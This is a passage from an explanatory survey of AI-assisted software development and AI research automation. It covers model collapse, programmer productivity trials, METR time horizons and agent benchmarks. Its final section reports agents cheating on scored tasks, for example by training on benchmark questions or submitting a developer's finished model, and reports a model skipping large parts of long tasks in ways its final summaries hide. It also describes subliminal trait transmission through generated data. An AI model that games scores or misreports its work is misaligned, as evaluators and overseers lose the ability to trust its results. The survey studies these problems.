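*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both schemes on real models. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old, the error on test stories rose with every generation, and by the eighth the text contained non-words. Adding the new stories to the old ones instead kept the error level or lowered it. Because this also made the collections larger, the researchers tried replacing the data with equally large collections of generated text. The models still got worse, though more slowly,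 which shows that keeping the earlier data helped by more than just increasing the amount of data.

The results for images were less reassuring. Face-generating models lost quality much more slowly with accumulated data, but their error still rose, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed. A 2026 review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, concludes that collapse is inevitable with generated data alone and that even a small share of it can do damage.

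The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while others also count lesser damage. Keeping the original data can prevent endless decline but still leave a model worse than one trained on more human text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real data in every generation.

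These experiments also pass each model's output to the next without the checking or selection that makes generated data useful, so errors accumulate. Developers usually filter what their models write and keep large amounts of human text, so the replacement experiment poorly predicts their results. They worry more about unknowingly collecting machine-written text from the web, which is why DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web pages. However, a filter that checks only for correctness could reduce variety if it keeps approving the same few ways of solving a problem.

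### Subliminal learning and inherited flaws

Generated data can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model.

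A likely explanation is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce certain digits. When a student has the same starting weights, learning to match those digits can also move it towards the teacher's other tendencies, such as favouring cats. The same digits have no such connection with cats in a network with different starting weights.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. One student named wolves in 98% of its answers when given the instructions used in its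 training, but in about 1% when given different ones.

Number lists are therefore an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but the evidence doesn't fully support calling the effect an "artifact". Nief and colleagues mainly studied favourite animals in small open models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there. A shared base model is also normal today. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for example, all five teachers descend from a single model, and the student begins as a merger of them.

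A student model learns how to behave from examples and can pick up any pattern in them, unlike von Neumann's machine, which built what its tape described and copied the tape without interpreting it. Even if developers remove every mention of a trait from the data, the student may still learn it, so they have to test the student as well.

Plainer flaws can also pass from one model to another, even without a shared base model. Yang and colleagues found that a few of their mathematics specialist's answers got stuck repeating themselves. These answers were long enough to make up a large share of the tokens used for the merger, and removing them brought the combined model up to the specialist's level on AIME 2025. Such flaws can also spread between companies. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using a training set that NVIDIA generated partly with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Mistakes that those models often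 make, and that NVIDIA's filters missed, could end up in EngGPT2's training data as ordinary wrong answers.

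## Controlled trials of programmers using AI

Preparing training data, running experiments and serving a finished model all depend on ordinary software, and people now write much of it with AI tools. Randomised trials can measure how much these tools help by randomly assigning which programmers may use AI, or on which tasks. Comparisons without random assignment are unreliable because programmers who use AI may differ from those who don't in skill or in the work they take on.

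Trials report their results in different ways, but most convert to uplift, which is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. If AI cuts the time for a task by a fraction r, the uplift is 1 / (1 − r). Halving the time gives an uplift of 2, and an uplift below 1 means AI slows people down.

### From one small task to whole companies

In the best-known early trial, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. According to *Echoes of AI* (2025), they recruited 95 freelance programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that sends web pages to a browser. Those with Copilot needed 55.8% less time, an uplift of about 2.3.

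The task suited AI unusually well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later ran its own trials. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, its researchers Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that the task in this earlier trial, writing a basic server, is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. The participants could also see the automatic tests their code had to pass.

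Other trials on set tasks gave mixed results. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found that AI made programmers at one company 21% faster, but *Echoes of AI* reports that this effect was not statistically significant after allowing for the programmers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. Weber and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people three Python tasks, and the participants met the requirements at a 65% higher rate with AI.

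Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their regular work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. In a separate analysis, Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review before merging. Access to Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the 26% gain came mostly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

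These experiments were much larger and more realistic than the Copilot trial, but they measured output less reliably. A developer with an AI assistant might split one change into three pull requests, or write longer code that does the same thing. Either would raise measured output without more work getting done.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues dealt with this problem by having developers list their tasks before random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each one. The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

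For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When it was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues then estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

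with an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but not of its exact size. Without the adjustment for task difficulty, the slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

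The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they never see the difference directly. AI may also make work feel quicker by making it easier, though METR found only mixed evidence for this.

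Screen recordings showed that, when using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and a slightly larger share with no visible activity on the screen.

Surveys of how productive programmers feel are therefore weak evidence of uplift, but they are very common. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites a review that found that studies mainly use satisfaction surveys to measure developers' productivity. The same caution applies at AI companies. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's trial can't be used to correct such figures, because its 16 participants used early-2025 tools,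 and other people using later tools may misjudge their speedup by a very different amount.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Many developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own. METR (2026) gives separate results for the returning and new developers:

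| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still believes that AI sped these developers up, and by more than the table shows, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to agree to work without AI.

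Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI cuts the time to half an hour on 40 of them and makes no difference on the other 60, so the total falls from 200 hours to 140, an uplift of 1.43. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the measured total falls from 160 hours to 130, an uplift of 1.23. If the developer withholds all 40, there is no measured uplift.

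METR's own data provide some evidence of this pattern. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 12% speedup on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. To test how far selection could move the result, the analyst also made assumptions that deliberately favour a high figure, and got an overall speedup of about 20%. This is not the analyst's best guess.

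METR's argument is convincing about the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size. Developers who avoid working without AI clearly value it, but that may be because it makes work less tiring rather than faster. The developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, so the expectations of those in the later trial are also uncertain evidence. Other problems could have biased the result in either direction. For example, some developers told METR that the quality of their work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task without AI.

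Agents also make time per task harder to measure, because a developer may work on one task while an agent runs on another. If two one-hour tasks overlap almost completely, the developer finishes both in little more than an hour, and it is unclear how much of that time belongs to each.

### A trial that compared two AI models

By late 2026, METR was trying a design in which every participant had access to AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants all had the same task, and each had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

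People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8x speedup. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. The task is also a real part of AI development, unlike writing a basic web server.

The figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. It also depends on how progress slows during the eight hours. If the last few hours with Opus 4.6 brought only small improvements, a model that gave slightly better results could appear to save several hours. As in Anthropic's test of new models on its training code, the goal and the score were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't extend to choosing what to work on.

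### Why the results differ

Much of the variation follows from a simple calculation. Let t be the time a developer needs for a task without AI, c the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and q the chance that the result is usable. If it isn't, the developer starts again without AI. The expected time with AI is

c + (1 − q)t

which is less than t only if q is greater than c/t.

Suppose that c is one hour and the AI succeeds half the time. A newcomer to the project who would need four hours for the task without AI will need three on average with it. A maintainer who would need 90 minutes will need 105 on average, which is 17% longer. The same tool can therefore speed up one person and slow down another, although the calculation ignores partly useful results, and an expert may also check the work faster.

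Familiarity with the code makes t smaller. In METR's first trial, developers slowed down more on tasks they knew more about, and they said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. The field experiments also fit this pattern, since junior developers gained more. The follow-up fits less well. Its new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, but their estimated uplift was lower than that of the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

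Strict quality standards lower q and raise c. Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

AI can save more time on a larger task if it can finish the work, but it is also more likely to get the task wrong. One developer in the follow-up avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. But *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the software company Snowflake, reports that agents there succeeded in 80% of attempts to change Java code and only 55% of attempts at changes that involved both Java and C++.

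The type of tool probably also matters. Accepting a suggested line of code saves a little typing, whereas an agent that works alone can free its user to do something else. But the trials with agents came later and used better models, and none of them randomly assigned people to one type of tool or the other. Better models could therefore explain some or all of the gain from more independent tools.

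These differences also make it hard to average results across studies. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research, with a typical study using only five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting.

### Are AI-written changes good enough to merge?

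Many coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, but a project's maintainers may still reject it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR experiments in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to try to measure whether maintainers would accept a change.

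More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would reject a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, and some count more than others. Programs check most of the behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

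One task is to make a single function handle all warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was correct, but a later change to the new function would have affected only the first line. The maintainer had classed this as a flaw that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for both versions, including these:

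| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The harder version lowered scores much more for the weaker models than for the stronger ones. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

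A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions passed every blocker, because failed solutions get zero and no solution can get more than 100%. If the passing solutions averaged 80%, the pass rate would be about 61%. The best model therefore produces an acceptable change at least about half the time, but a person still has to find out which changes are acceptable.

Grading standards greatly affect such figures. Snowflake tested agents on 65 changes that its engineers had already made and merged, using only hidden tests to judge success. The best agent solved 62 at least once in three attempts. FrontierCode's stricter grading doesn't explain the whole gap, because its tasks are different and Snowflake's figure allows three attempts.

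Checking takes time even when the code is good. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after the companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but completed tasks and product features showed no statistically significant rise. The share of pull requests to which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. The average time from submission to merging rose from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the companies may have contributed, but it supports METR's doubts that more pull requests mean more finished work.

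### How far the results apply to AI development

Engineers at an AI company resemble the developers in METR's trials. They are skilled, know their code well and rely on unwritten knowledge, all of which makes it harder for AI to help them. But AI researchers also write many short programs for single experiments. These need little documentation and don't have to fit into a million lines of older code, so AI may save more time on them than METR's trials suggest.

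Mistakes can be harder to notice in AI research than in other programming. A bug in a website often produces a visible error, but a bug in training code may only make the new model slightly worse. The researcher might then blame the idea being tested and abandon it. The time AI saves in writing an experiment is worth less if more of the results are wrong.

Programming is also only part of the work. If it takes up 40% of a research project's time, then by Amdahl's law, making the programming 1.2 times as fast would make the whole project 1.07 times as fast, and making it 1.8 times as fast would make the project about 1.22 times as fast.

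## Tests of AI agents on machine learning research

Trials with programmers measure what a person and an AI achieve together. To find out what an AI can do alone, researchers give an agent a task from machine learning research, a computer to work on and a budget, then score what it produces. They often have skilled people do the same task to compare the scores.

The task determines which part of research a test isolates. Rerunning someone else's experiment takes engineering skill but no new ideas. Speeding up a training program takes many small ideas, each of which the agent can check within minutes. Designing a worthwhile experiment takes research judgement, and few tests cover it because people have to mark the results.

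### The first research tests

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent's score is the share of competitions in which its model would have won a medal. The best system at launch, an agent program running OpenAI's o1, scored 16.9%. By February 2026, according to Clark, an agent program running Gemini 3 had reached 64.4%. Both the base model and the agent program had changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase. The organisers of each competition had already chosen the problem, collected the data and defined the measure of accuracy, so the agent only had to build the model.

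Other tests measure whether agents can reproduce published research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared it solved. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) is harder because agents have to write a paper's code themselves. At its release, the best agent earned about 21% of the marks across 20 papers, and people with machine learning PhDs did better on the papers they tried.

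METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel, under different time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found a fairly good solution and then gained little from more time.

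Those models are long out of date, but METR has seen the same pattern in other tests. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents often do simple tasks faster than people but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow.

### METR's time horizon

METR now combines tasks from RE-Bench with others in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to put models on a single scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. The AI itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

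1. Paid professionals attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times is a task's length, and METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

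The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, h was 4 hours 49 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only 27 minutes. Those two points give a b of about 0.58, and the curve then predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks. Success falls so gradually that a long time horizon says little about how reliable a model is on short tasks.

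A 50% success rate also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons grew very quickly between 2024 and 2026:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
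| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic estimates that it has more recently doubled about every four months.

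The latest estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all of the tasks. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview depends as much on the test's limits as on the model's ability.

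In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

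### How much the time horizon can show

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the reanalysis took account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

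Equal growth in the time horizon also doesn't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. Some of the rise between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing this range, but the later rise from about five hours to 16 did not.

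A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, and its main evidence is METR's own list of differences between the tasks and ordinary work. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of limited resources, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR adds that its professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the project might need much less time.

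Results from real research are indeed lower. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours on that work, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do, by a margin that grows every month.

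Part of this gap may come from how the two organisations measure time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors a whole day. The figures also come from different models. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that time horizons were a third to a half as long on AI companies' internal tasks as on METR's, and found no sign that the difference was growing quickly. Naam had several more months of data. Both sources agree that METR's figures are too high for ordinary research work, so "16 hours" does not mean two days of a researcher's job.

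### Turning a base model into a useful one

PostTrainBench is closer to building a successor than most of METR's tasks. A base model, which has been through only the first and longest stage of training, can continue a piece of text but is poor at following instructions or solving problems. Developers improve it with further training, called post-training. In PostTrainBench, an agent does this work on a small open model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The agent has to find or generate training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results.

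The test uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, medical questions and other skills. In each run, the agent tries to raise one model's score on one benchmark. The baselines are the versions that the models' developers released after post-training. Clark reports that in April 2026 the best agents, running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged between 25% and 28%, while the developers' versions averaged 51%.

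The agents should have had an easier job than the developers, because an agent could tune a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, while the developers needed one version that did everything. However, the developers probably had far more compute and staff time. The result therefore shows that agents could complete this stage of development without help, but not how they would compare with a person who had the same budget.

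Even an agent that matched the developers would not have replicated itself in the demanding sense, because the models it trained were much less capable than the one it ran on. The agent also started with a base model that was already trained, and that training takes most of the compute. Still, a technique that improves a small model may be worth testing on a larger one.

### Speeding up a training program

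Anthropic's training-speed test covers a narrower part of development. Claude gets a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark gives the average speedups for four models:

| Date | Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
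| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. Mythos Preview did far better, but this doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person, because nobody has reported how far a person would get in a week, and later speedups are usually harder to find than early ones. Anthropic says the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, and recommends comparing models with each other instead.

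By contrast, AI agents made only small gains in a test that started from a well-optimised program. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models one of the latest versions and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

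METR compared these results with the cost of human work. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each step, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to find a 1% speedup, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is the better value only at smaller budgets. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300.

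At $2,500 for each 1%, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4% from people, compared with at most 1.5% from the agents. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The speedrun's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas and praised one of GPT-5.5's in particular, but found many of them unoriginal.

The speedrun is probably the better guide to how much an agent would improve a leading company's training code, which skilled engineers have already worked on for years. AlphaEvolve achieved a similar gain when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The 52-fold speedup is more relevant to new code that nobody has had time to optimise, such as a program for a single experiment.

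Redwood Research had a similar experience in early 2026, when it set agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. The agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and a lot of it waiting for runs to finish. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones deserved more effort.

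### An automated safety-research project

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that left more of the thinking to the agents. They worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. This matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In experiments, the weaker model can stand in for those people.

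The researchers defined a floor, which is the weak model's own performance, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. They then trained the strong model with only the weak one's supervision. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

(performance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that recovers a quarter of the gap brings the strong model to 65%, and one that recovers all of it brings the model to 80%, as if it had trained on correct answers.

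Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23%. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, and their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of agent time.

The agents designed all the experiments, which goes well beyond speeding up a program that someone else wrote. But people chose the problem and created the scoring rules, and a researcher gave the agents their initial direction. The agents also spent more time on the problem than the two researchers did. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents worked 800 hours and the researchers 80, though a company can buy the extra 720 hours much more easily from agents than from people.

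A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production models, the full-size models that Anthropic offers to customers. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, so human researchers could have had the same problem. Another possible reason is that the agents tried a great many methods against the same score. The method that scores best in such a search is likely to suit the particular models and data in the experiment, just as EURISKO's fleets suited the details of a game's rules. The agents solved the problem as their score defined it, but Anthropic did not get a method it could simply apply to its next model.

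### Choosing the next step

None of these scores measures research judgement directly. Anthropic tried to measure it using records of its researchers' work from January to March 2026. The researchers had been using Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models everything before the detour and asked each one what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

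The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. The difference is about 17 of the 129 moments, roughly twice what chance alone would typically produce if the two models had faced separate sets of moments. This is moderately good evidence that the newer model was better.

Anthropic chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so the result isn't evidence that the newer model had better judgement than they did. Selecting moments by how well the researcher chose can by itself make an equally good model look far better or far worse. Suppose that a researcher and a model each pick a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other, and that the judge picks a winner at random when both steps are good or both are bad. Over all moments, the model wins half the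 time. At moments when the researcher chose badly, the model wins whenever it chooses well and half the time when it doesn't, or 85% of the time altogether. At moments when the researcher chose well, it wins only 35% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a like-for-like comparison, and it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. On these, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. Both 64% and 20% fall below the figures for an equally skilled model in the example. Real moments differ from the example because some are difficult for everyone, but together the results suggest that the models still chose worse steps than the researchers on average.

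The judging may also have helped the models at the 129 detours. The judge could see how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so any problems with it were not discovered. A judge might also rate text from a model like itself more highly. The result for the strong human choices shows that any such bias was not large enough to make the models win everywhere.

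METR's November update included tasks that tested judgement differently. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is a normal part of developing a successor, since a team can't tell whether a new model is better without one. The test-design result is therefore more informative than a preference between two next steps, though it covers only one kind of design task.

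Redwood Research also found poor judgement to be the biggest obstacle when it tried to automate small safety projects. Its agents made bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Redwood could often compensate by having them work much more thoroughly, which included doing a lot of low-value work. This is practical when each experiment is small, but not when each one requires a large training run.

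### Why clear scores favour AI

Automatic scoring helps AI in two ways. Developers can use the scores for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at tasks that have them. An agent working on a new task can also write its own tests, run them after every change and fix whatever fails. Even an agent with poor judgement can make a lot of progress this way, because it finds most of its mistakes before they do much damage.

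Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas. On METR's tasks it was about 12 hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, but the agent often can't run the same check while it works. This comparison rests largely on one researcher's projects, but it suggests that the agent's ability to check its own progress is a major reason for the difference. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

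Much of AI research lacks this advantage. Researchers need an expensive experiment to confirm that a change improves a full-scale training run, and judgement to interpret a surprising result. Tests with automatic scores therefore overstate how much of the whole job an AI can do. Even in programming, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems.

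### Cheating on scored tasks

An agent can also exploit a clear score. In PostTrainBench, for example, it could raise its score by training on the benchmark's questions, or by submitting the developer's finished model instead of training one itself. Reinforcement learning can encourage such tricks when nobody notices them.

Cheating was still common in some research tasks in late 2026. In the kernel experiments of Srikanth and colleagues, the rate was between 32% and 55%. Those figures cover only one kind of task and don't separate deliberate deception from honest failure.

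Even a modest amount of undetected cheating can distort a time horizon. Suppose cheating raises an agent's success rate on tasks of a certain length from 45% to 55%, and increases the odds of success by the same factor at every other length. If the agent's success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's does, its time horizon doubles. METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. This is one reason an evaluation that could in theory take a day takes at least one or two weeks.

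Agents can also mislead without breaking any rule. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 consistently skipped large parts of long tasks, and later models sometimes stopped before finishing. A person who checks only the final summary could easily miss this.

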